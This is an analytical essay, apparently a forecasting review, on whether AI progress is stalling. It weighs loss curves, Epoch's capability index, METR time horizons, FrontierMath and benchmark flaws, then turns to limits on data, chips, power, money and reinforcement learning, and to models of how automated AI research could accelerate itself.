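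GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and disappointed many people. Users resented suddenly losing older models, and a fault in the software that chose between versions of GPT-5 made it seem worse than it was. Critics, including Marcus, took the launch as proof that scaling had failed. But Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it was not a test of scale. People were also comparing it with reasoning models that OpenAI had released only months earlier. The improvement over GPT-4, the previous whole-numbered version, was very large.

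Some careful forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. An AI reached it in July 2025, a few weeks before the disappointment over GPT-5.

### The loss curve that OpenAI published

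Outsiders had to judge the pretraining claims from rumours until late 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). It gives the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and it is below 0.8 for the newest models.

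Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these points. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the first rate and under eight months at the second.

The slow stretch supports the reports of 2024, at least for OpenAI. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) sees so little pretraining gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) that he credits most of the progress in those years to later stages of training. The fast stretch is evidence against the expectation that pretraining would stay slow. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka holds that the data finally support the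 view that pretraining has not plateaued.

The scaling law could have held throughout the slow stretch, because it predicts loss from model size and data, whereas the chart plots loss over time. A company that spends three years releasing smaller, cheaper models will show little improvement on such a chart even if the law holds perfectly.

There are also reasons to be cautious about the acceleration. Mowshowitz relays Toby Ord's concern that it could be an artefact of the measurement. The test text is all code, so a company that trains on more code may improve on it without predicting other text any better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* points out that the figures are hard to compare with other companies' because companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term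 research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

### How Epoch builds its index

Loss covers only the first stage of training. To judge AI as a whole we need a measure of what finished models can do, and it has to outlast any single test. Epoch's capability index borrows a method from school examinations, where different pupils sit different papers. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

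score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch collects many models' scores on many benchmarks and finds the values that fit the whole collection best. A model doesn't have to take every test, because models that took two tests link their difficulties. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

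Suppose s is 0.1 for some benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, one 20 points more capable scores 88%, and one 40 points more capable scores 98%. The second 20-point gain in capability raises the score much less than the first, so a saturated benchmark need not flatten the index as long as harder benchmarks remain.

GPT-4 scores 125.8 on this scale, o1 scores 142.3 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. Growth sped up after April 2024, and the index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, according to a later Epoch update with data to the start of September 2026. The index therefore kept rising through the reports of late 2024 and after the disappointment of August 2025. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, calls smarter than its predecessors but less useful in many ways.

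An index point has no natural meaning, which limits what a straight line can show. Fifteen points may be worth more or less to a user at one end of the scale than at the other. The index also uses mostly tests that a computer can mark.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon uses a more natural unit, the time skilled people take to complete software tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three tests because no single one was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for recent models. One consists of 66 small steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds each, while the hardest consists of research problems on which experts can make progress in eight hours.

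Each model attempts the tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the time humans take. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that curve crosses 50%. It does not measure how long the model takes or how long it can run.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives GPT-4 a horizon of 4 minutes, o1 40 minutes and GPT-5 about 3 hours. Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR had re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for that version, partly because some were no longer available, and a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time cluster around four months, and Williams, citing METR's November update, gives three to four.

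The suite then ran out of hard tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails a good share of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress, so a year-long stall could go undetected. Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. In May METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

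One forum analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, put the recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. The reason it gave was that reinforcement learning had started from a small share of compute. A company that uses 1% of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that tenfold with little effect on its total budget, but once the share reaches half, it can at most double. METR's November figures show no clear slowdown, but the forecast period has another year left.

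Those figures come from a longer suite with more open-ended tasks, which METR describes in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz thought one could argue that public models alone show a step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He rejected that reading once he included Anthropic's unreleased models. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence.

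### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch's collection of original mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

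The two scores are not strictly comparable. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) explains that Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so some of the early failures may have been due to faulty problems rather than the model. But corrections to the test cannot account for most of the rise from solving 5% of the problems to solving nearly all of them. Mathematicians are also using AI to get results outside benchmarks. Williams reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have since verified it.

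### The best evidence on the sceptics' side

The 50% horizon overstates how useful a model is when people need to rely on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, about the same as older models. If a model made independent mistakes at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, or 93 minutes here. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was instead nearly eleven times its 80% horizon, which suggests that it was bad at some kinds of short task. Extending METR's curve to 99% reliability gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but the curve is not trustworthy that far from its data.

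This evidence of a stall was soon out of date. By early 2026, the 80% horizon had reached 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam, a futurist who is sceptical about runaway self-improvement, has a better argument based on work inside AI companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from benchmarks give horizons 41 and 33 times as long. METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. That could explain much of the difference, but it would still leave a factor of three or four. Naam also finds that the real-work horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

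In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus objects to the horizon itself. He praises the care that went into METR's problems but thinks human time is a strange measure of their difficulty for a machine. One problem, which requires a programmer to match payments across time zones and currencies, took experts nearly 24 hours on average. He has a point, since work that takes a person an hour can be easy for a model, and work that takes a minute can be hard. But if human time were unrelated to difficulty for models, success would not fall with task length as regularly as METR finds.

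The kind of task may matter more than its length. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists ways that METR's benchmark tasks differ from real work, which METR acknowledges. A program must be able to score the answer, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and few mistakes have serious consequences. Reinforcement learning works best under the same conditions, because it needs a quick and clear signal of success. Models should therefore improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark.

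METR tested this directly in its November update by asking models to design new evaluations. Its staff judged none of them useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This is probably the sceptics' strongest evidence, because designing a good evaluation is much more like choosing a research direction than like fixing a bug. But a single set of results cannot show whether models' judgement is improving slowly or not at all.

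Flaws in a benchmark can exaggerate progress or make it seem to have stalled. For years companies competed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. OpenAI's audit, which Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores. OpenAI also examined the 138 problems that models most often failed, about a quarter of the set, and found that at least 59% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A perfect programmer who had never seen the expected answers would therefore score no more than about 84%, so a plateau at that level would be caused by the faulty tests rather than by a stall in the models' progress.

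A further objection is that scores don't account for cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR compared AI agents with people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, so $10,000 of human work should buy roughly 4%. With budgets of up to $10,000 a run, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real gains, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR stresses that the human figure is very uncertain. By these estimates, agents in mid-2026 still cost more than people for all but small improvements, but they had gone from useless to somewhat useful in about a year. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argues more broadly that just maintaining the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources.

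### Why the record cannot exclude a later plateau

Sceptics were wrong that AI as a whole had stopped improving in 2022, late 2024 or August 2025, since every broad measure kept rising after each date. Their best evidence is about how much the gains are worth, not whether they happened. The narrower claim about pretraining has more support, because OpenAI's pretraining loss fell slowly for about three years. There is little evidence on open-ended judgement, where a plateau would matter most for automated research.

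It also cannot show that growth will continue. Suppose an exponential curve starts at a horizon of one hour, roughly where METR put the best models in early 2025, and doubles every four months. If growth actually follows Ord's logistic equation, with a ceiling of 1,000 hours (about six months of full-time work), the logistic curve is at 1,000E / (999 + E) hours when the exponential reaches E hours.

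| Months from the start | Exponential | Logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 hours | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10 hours | 9.9 hours | 1% |
| 27 | 100 hours | 91 hours | 9% |
| 40 | 1,000 hours | 500 hours | 50% |
| 53 | 10,000 hours | 909 hours | 91% |

After 13 months the curves differ by about five minutes, while METR's interval for a real model at that point ran from 5 to 66 hours. After 27 months they differ by 9%, and METR's March 2026 correction lowered some models' horizons by more than that. Even with more than two years of excellent data, a forecaster could not tell which curve AI was on, yet two years later one horizon would be more than ten times the other.

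The same arithmetic doesn't support the claim that the ceiling is near. It is also unclear whether a system that levelled off at six months of work could take over AI research. Predicting a plateau, or ruling one out, requires evidence about what drives the growth, starting with the supply of data, chips and money.

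## Whether data, computing power and money can keep growing

A scaling law predicts lower loss only as long as developers keep adding parameters, text and compute. Each has its own supply, and none can grow severalfold a year forever. Deliberate pauses aside, progress would plateau when one of them ran short and nothing replaced it. A plateau would matter most if it came before AI could do AI research.

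### How long the text lasts

By 2024 the largest known training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, since updated with figures to 2024) estimates how long the public web could keep up with that growth. It puts Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. When the uncertainty in each number is included, the central estimate is 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

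Developers can use only about 10–40% of this text without making the model worse, but they can train on the same text several times. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this repetition is worth up to five times as much fresh text. The two adjustments nearly cancel, leaving an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens. That is 40 times the size of a 10-trillion-token training set, which would grow to match the stock in just over four years at 2.4-fold a year. Their median date for using up the stock is 2028, and they think it very likely that it will run out by 2032. If developers train small models on extra text to make them cheaper to run, the stock runs out about a year sooner.

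Demand for training text grows so fast that even large errors in the estimate of the stock barely change the date of the shortage. Doubling the stock would delay it by about ten months. Private messages and closed social media would bring the raw total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and using them would be a grave violation of privacy.

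Chan and colleagues also expect that after 2028 the internet will not supply new text fast enough to sustain today's pace. They cite Villalobos and colleagues for this, so it is not an independent estimate.

A training run that used the whole stock, with 20 tokens per parameter, would take about 5×10^28 operations, or 2,500 times what GPT-4 probably took. By Hoffmann's formula, its loss would be only about 0.05 above the floor, compared with 0.25 for Chinchilla. This applies the formula far beyond its tested range. But if it is even roughly right, models will have little room left to improve at predicting web text by the time the supply runs out, at least as measured by loss.

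### Text written by models

In *Will scaling work?* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set out the dispute over data as a dialogue between a sceptic and a believer. The sceptic thinks that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 100,000 times more data than exists, and that nobody has shown that reinforcement learning can add abilities a model lacks. The believer replies that a model good enough to succeed once in a hundred attempts can learn from that success, then attempt something harder. Patel gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would produce AGI by 2040. He thought the approach would fail if models could not learn from data they had generated themselves.

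Such synthetic data is plentiful. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by 2024, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered output tends to produce more uniform and less realistic text, and Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which training on synthetic data brought diminishing or negative returns. Mixing in human text reduces the damage.

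Training a model on its own output works much better when a program can check that output. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 1% of the time. Ten thousand attempts yield about 100 correct solutions, and keeping only those gives a training set far better than the model's usual work, because the checker adds information the model did not have. AlphaZero learned board games this way, with the rules determining who had won. Chan and colleagues credit the same approach for recent progress in mathematics and coding, though they are unsure how widely it applies. It suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a training program and soon measure whether the change helped. Experiments in biology are slower and noisier.

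A narrower version of the sceptic's worry remains. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay predicting that scaling will falter, cites signs that training models to reason mostly draws out abilities they already had from pretraining. There is some evidence against this, including a 2025 experiment, ProRL, in which prolonged reinforcement learning led a small model to strategies that its original version had not shown. Whether such training creates new abilities also matters less if drawing out and combining old ones is enough to do research. So far the shortage of text has had no visible effect on OpenAI's published loss, which fell faster in 2026 than before.

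### Electricity and chips

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) is the most detailed study of the physical limits. Compute for the largest training runs was then growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2×10^29 operations, exceeding GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Epoch AI examined whether any of four constraints would prevent a run of that size.

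| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030, in operations | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single campus (1–5 gigawatts) | 1×10^28 to 3×10^29 | 500 to 15,000 |
| Power across several sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip production | 1×10^29 to 5×10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data, including images and video | 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
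| Latency | 3×10^30 to 1×10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

Latency limits how fast a model can be trained. A calculation has to pass through a network's layers in order, and each update to the parameters has to wait for the one before. Extra chips let a developer process more text per update, but past a certain amount this hardly helps, so a very large run takes a minimum length of time no matter how many chips it uses.

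Power is likely to run short first. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters on 16,000 chips, which needed 27 megawatts of power, including cooling and other equipment. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by then, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long, together cutting the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would still need about 200 times as much power as Llama's training did, or around 6 gigawatts. For comparison, Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* later put the capacity of all AI data centres in the United States at 5 gigawatts.

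Epoch AI guessed that American AI data centres might have 30 gigawatts of power by 2030, and that the best-supplied company could devote about 8 of them to one training run. The central estimates therefore leave only a little room for the trend to continue. A company could get more power by paying for new power stations three to five years ahead. The next constraint on Epoch AI's list was chips, whose production is limited by the supply of fast memory and by advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processor.

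Newer figures suggest that the total supply of computing power is still growing fast, though more slowly than training runs did. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection updated to November 2026, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The largest computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, as in the second. Shortages of memory and packaging had evidently not stopped output from growing, although Broadcom's gain may have come at another supplier's expense.

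A company's compute can grow faster than the world's only if the company takes a larger share of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, a 25% share would reach 100% in three years. AI power use is split about equally between training, experiments and serving users, so moving everything to training after that would only about triple the compute used for training. Around 2028 to 2030, the leading companies' compute growth would therefore have to slow to roughly the growth rate of chip production, unless chip production speeds up.

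### How long anyone can pay

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Those rates are close to what continued scaling requires, but they are too fast to last long.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and computation getting about 1.3 times cheaper. With growth rounded up to fivefold, the cost of the largest training run rises by 5/1.3, or about 3.8-fold a year. Companies don't publish what their runs cost, so the table starts from two guesses for 2026. The higher guess would be a quarter of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year.

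| Year | Compute, relative to 2026 | Cost from a $1 billion start | Cost from a $10 billion start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5 | $3.8 billion | $38 billion |
| 2028 | 25 | $15 billion | $150 billion |
| 2029 | 125 | $57 billion | $570 billion |
| 2030 | 625 | $220 billion | $2.2 trillion |

One percent of world output is a little over $1 trillion. The cost of the more expensive run passes that in about three and a half years, and the cost of the cheaper one in a little over five. A tenfold error in today's cost therefore changes when the limit is reached by less than two years. Investors might balk much earlier, since a company that spends $570 billion on one model has to expect extraordinary revenue from it. If training compute grew only threefold a year, the more expensive run would take five and a half years to reach $1 trillion.

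Once budgets stop growing, physical compute can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper. *Slowdown After 2028* expects that after 2027–2029, an increase in training compute that now takes one year will take three or four. Compute would then grow about 1.5- to 1.7-fold a year, and repeating the scaling of the six years or so after ChatGPT would take another 20 to 25 years. The essay concludes that if AI has not reached the crucial abilities by about 2030, it might take decades to do so.

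Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic and argues that investment, data, hardware and energy can all stay on trend until 2030, and probably will. It lists three credible reasons they might not: a change in investor sentiment or regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and large-scale automation of research, which could speed up progress. It does not address growth after 2030. The two assessments differ by a couple of years over how long the present pace can last, which is a small gap for a forecast of this kind.

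### Reinforcement learning as a new input

Until 2024, the inputs that mattered were mostly those used in pretraining. Reasoning models added two more, the compute used for reinforcement learning and the compute used for inference (running the finished model). A developer can improve a reasoning model's answers by letting it write more before answering.

Reinforcement learning at first used much less compute than pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, note that DeepSeek used 3.75% as much compute to train R1-Zero with reinforcement learning as it did for pretraining. A developer in that position can multiply its reinforcement learning compute by about 27 before it matches pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

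Khatri and colleagues wanted to know whether the gains follow a predictable curve. They spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mainly on training a model with 8 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems, and measured how often it solved 1,000 problems kept out of training. The success rate R followed an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used, R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For their best method, A was 61% and B was about 2. With B equal to 2, a model has made 90% of its eventual gain at three times M and 99% at ten times M. Another tenfold increase in compute would add less than 1% of the gain.

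The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. Any success rate has to flatten before it reaches 100%, so the S-shape comes partly from the measure itself. But a ceiling of 61% is low enough to be a real limit of that model and method.

The ceiling depends on the model and how it is trained, so it is not a limit of reinforcement learning in general. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison. Larger batches of problems and longer written reasoning also raised it. A much larger model had a far higher ceiling and surpassed the small model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Reinforcement learning and pretraining therefore complement each other, and a company that hits the ceiling can raise it by training a bigger base model, if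 it can still afford one.

It is less clear whether the ceiling can be predicted in advance. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a formula that has no ceiling, in which each multiple of compute adds the same amount. Both fitted the measured range almost perfectly, because the flattening appears only late in training, beyond what most developers can afford. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute for mathematics and for average scores, and less so for coding and planning. By contrast, OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss extended to 10,000 times the compute used to fit it. No one can yet predict with comparable confidence where more reinforcement learning will stop improving models.

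### Ord's case for a slowdown

Toby Ord thinks these two new inputs, reinforcement learning and inference, will be much harder to scale than the old ones. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compares them using benchmark results from OpenAI's reasoning models. Letting a model write 100 times as much improved scores about as much as giving it 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning cost 3.75% as much as its pretraining, so a 10,000-fold increase from there would cost 375 times as much as pretraining.

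He infers that reinforcement learning brought large gains only because it started from almost nothing, and that most further gains will have to come from longer answers. Developers pay for training once, but longer answers add to the cost of every use. The summary at the top of the essay's forum version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, adds that the scaling of pretraining had also stalled. It concludes that compute will bring less progress than many expect and that timelines are longer.

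This matters for rapid takeoff because the case for it assumes a company can run huge numbers of automated researchers on the chips it already has. If each has to write 100 times as much to do good research, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the framing is useful but argues that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Tadepalli cites estimates that the price of a fixed benchmark score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year. Even at the low end, a 100-fold increase in the cost of a task would be reversed in about two years. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing power grew 2.6-fold.

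Ord's point about the low starting base seems right, and no later result has refuted it. His ratio of 10,000 to 100 is much less certain because it comes from one company's models in an early period. Falling prices are a good answer to Ord for anything AI can already do, but a weaker one for the newest abilities, which are expensive when they first appear. Demand for tokens has also been growing much faster than supply. A company might therefore have a system that can do excellent research a year or two before it can afford to run very many copies.

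### How fast software improves

Better algorithms could make up for slower growth in chips, but researchers disagree widely about how fast algorithms improve. The estimates below come from studies that Tadepalli compares, except the fourth, which Chan and colleagues use.

| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to pretrain a language model to a fixed performance, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
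| Compute to reach a fixed performance at classifying images | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Cost of running an open model at a fixed score on graduate science questions, with cheaper hardware excluded | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Compute to train a model to a fixed capability | 6.3-fold | not given |
| Only those training improvements that help equally at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | not given |

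Several estimates put the rate at around threefold a year. Falling prices suggest far more, but prices also reflect cheaper chips, changes in profit margins and extra spending on training to get a small model that is cheap to run. That extra spending shifts some of the cost from running the model to training it, as well as reducing the overall cost.

The lowest figure raises a more serious problem. It comes from experiments that retrained older types of network with and without particular inventions, then extended the results to the largest models. The results account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency over the period, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The transformer, for example, saves a lot of compute in a large model but little in a small one. If models are growing while algorithmic progress is measured, part of what looks like better software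 comes from having more chips. Tadepalli finds that published rates of algorithmic progress differ by an order of magnitude, and that this uncertainty affects his forecast of an intelligence explosion more than any other.

### What software would have to replace

If physical training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and a 10,000-fold increase takes under four years. If limits on chips and money then slow the growth of physical compute to 1.5-fold a year around 2030, while algorithms keep improving threefold, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the same increase takes about six years. Progress would still be fast by the standards of most technologies.

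If the low estimate is right, the slowdown would be much worse. Improvements that depend on scale would mostly end as models stopped growing, and with software contributing only a 1.09-fold gain a year, the 10,000-fold increase would take almost 19 years.

If physical computing power grew more slowly, then to keep up the earlier pace software would have to improve eightfold a year instead of threefold, doubling its efficiency every four months instead of every seven or eight. Human researchers have not sustained that rate by any of the fixed-performance estimates above. They would also have to find the extra gains while the compute for their experiments grew more slowly. Continued rapid progress after about 2030 would therefore depend on AI doing much more of the research itself, and on that research producing results fast enough to justify the effort.

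## When automated research would speed itself up

Automated research could speed itself up because better AI would enlarge the research workforce, which would then produce even better AI. Other technologies have similar loops. For example, faster chips run better chip-design programs, but engineers still have to do most of the designing.

The automated workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will need about as much computing power to run as today's. If they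 needed 100 times as much, the same chips would supply 200,000 researchers, still far more than any AI company has.

Diminishing returns work against the loop, because researchers can find each idea only once and tend to find the easy ones first. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data, as Hoffmann's team did. Further improvements take more work, so progress accelerates only if the workforce grows faster than the work each improvement needs.

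### Three cases

The returns to research effort, r, measure how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before.

Under full automation on fixed chips, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. If twice as many researchers do twice as much work, then

time for one doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

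When r is 1.4, each doubling takes 1.64 times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers are doing it, so it takes 0.82 times as long. When r is 0.7, the research needed grows 2.69-fold while the number of researchers only doubles, so each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. When r is 1, both double, so each doubling takes as long as the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes six months.

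| r | Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | Time needed, relative to the previous doubling | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 1 month | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 | 1.35 | 7 years | 27 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times as efficient. With r at 1.4, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 33 months, which nobody expects. Chan and colleagues say that r must eventually drop below 1 because AI progress will reach physical limits, but they do not know how far away those limits are.

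An r below 1 rules out acceleration that sustains itself, but it still allows a large burst of progress. In an extreme case, r is 0.7, efficiency has been doubling every 7.6 months (threefold growth a year), and automation multiplies research effort by 100 overnight. The first doubling then takes about two days. Each later one takes 1.35 times as long as the last, so the pace falls back to its old level after about 15 doublings, which together take less than two years. In practice, automation would be gradual, and no company could test ideas that quickly on the same chips.

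### How crowding changes the speed

Twice as many researchers may not do twice as much useful work, because some of them will pursue the same ideas. Economists allow for this with an equation for the growth of software efficiency, A:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the research effort at a given moment. λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

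When research is fully automated and the stock of chips is fixed, E is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This growth rate rises over time if λ is larger than β, and the difference between them determines how quickly it rises. Because the returns to research effort are r = λ/β, λ is larger than β exactly when r is above 1. The simpler calculation above is the case in which λ is 1.

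Chan and colleagues use this equation to estimate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if r kept its value and nothing else slowed it. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, an estimate of how fast better software is now improving training efficiency. Nine doublings then take about 17 months and bring the pace to just over ten times the starting pace.

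The λ value of 1.40 is odd because it implies that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas Tadepalli and Ord both assume that duplicated work keeps λ from exceeding 1. With the same r, reaching ten times today's pace takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5. If λ is 0.5 and efficiency starts out growing only threefold a year, it takes about six years. The estimate of a year and a half is therefore near the fast end of the range that r alone implies. However, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any initial boost from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of automated ones.

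It also treats every kind of software progress as an increase in the number of researchers. This is reasonable for improvements that make a model cheaper to run. But improvements in training efficiency let a company train a more capable model on the same chips, and Chan and colleagues say that treating the extra capability as a proportionally larger workforce is potentially questionable.

### Estimates of r

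Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast research effort and software efficiency grow. If effort doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), used this method on several areas of software and got estimates from 1 to 4. In the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated r at 1.2, using data from computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues had earlier estimated it at 0.83 for computer chess.

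Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made separate estimates for three subfields of AI in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). The central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The ranges in the table come from Tadepalli.

| Study | Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several areas of software | none | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
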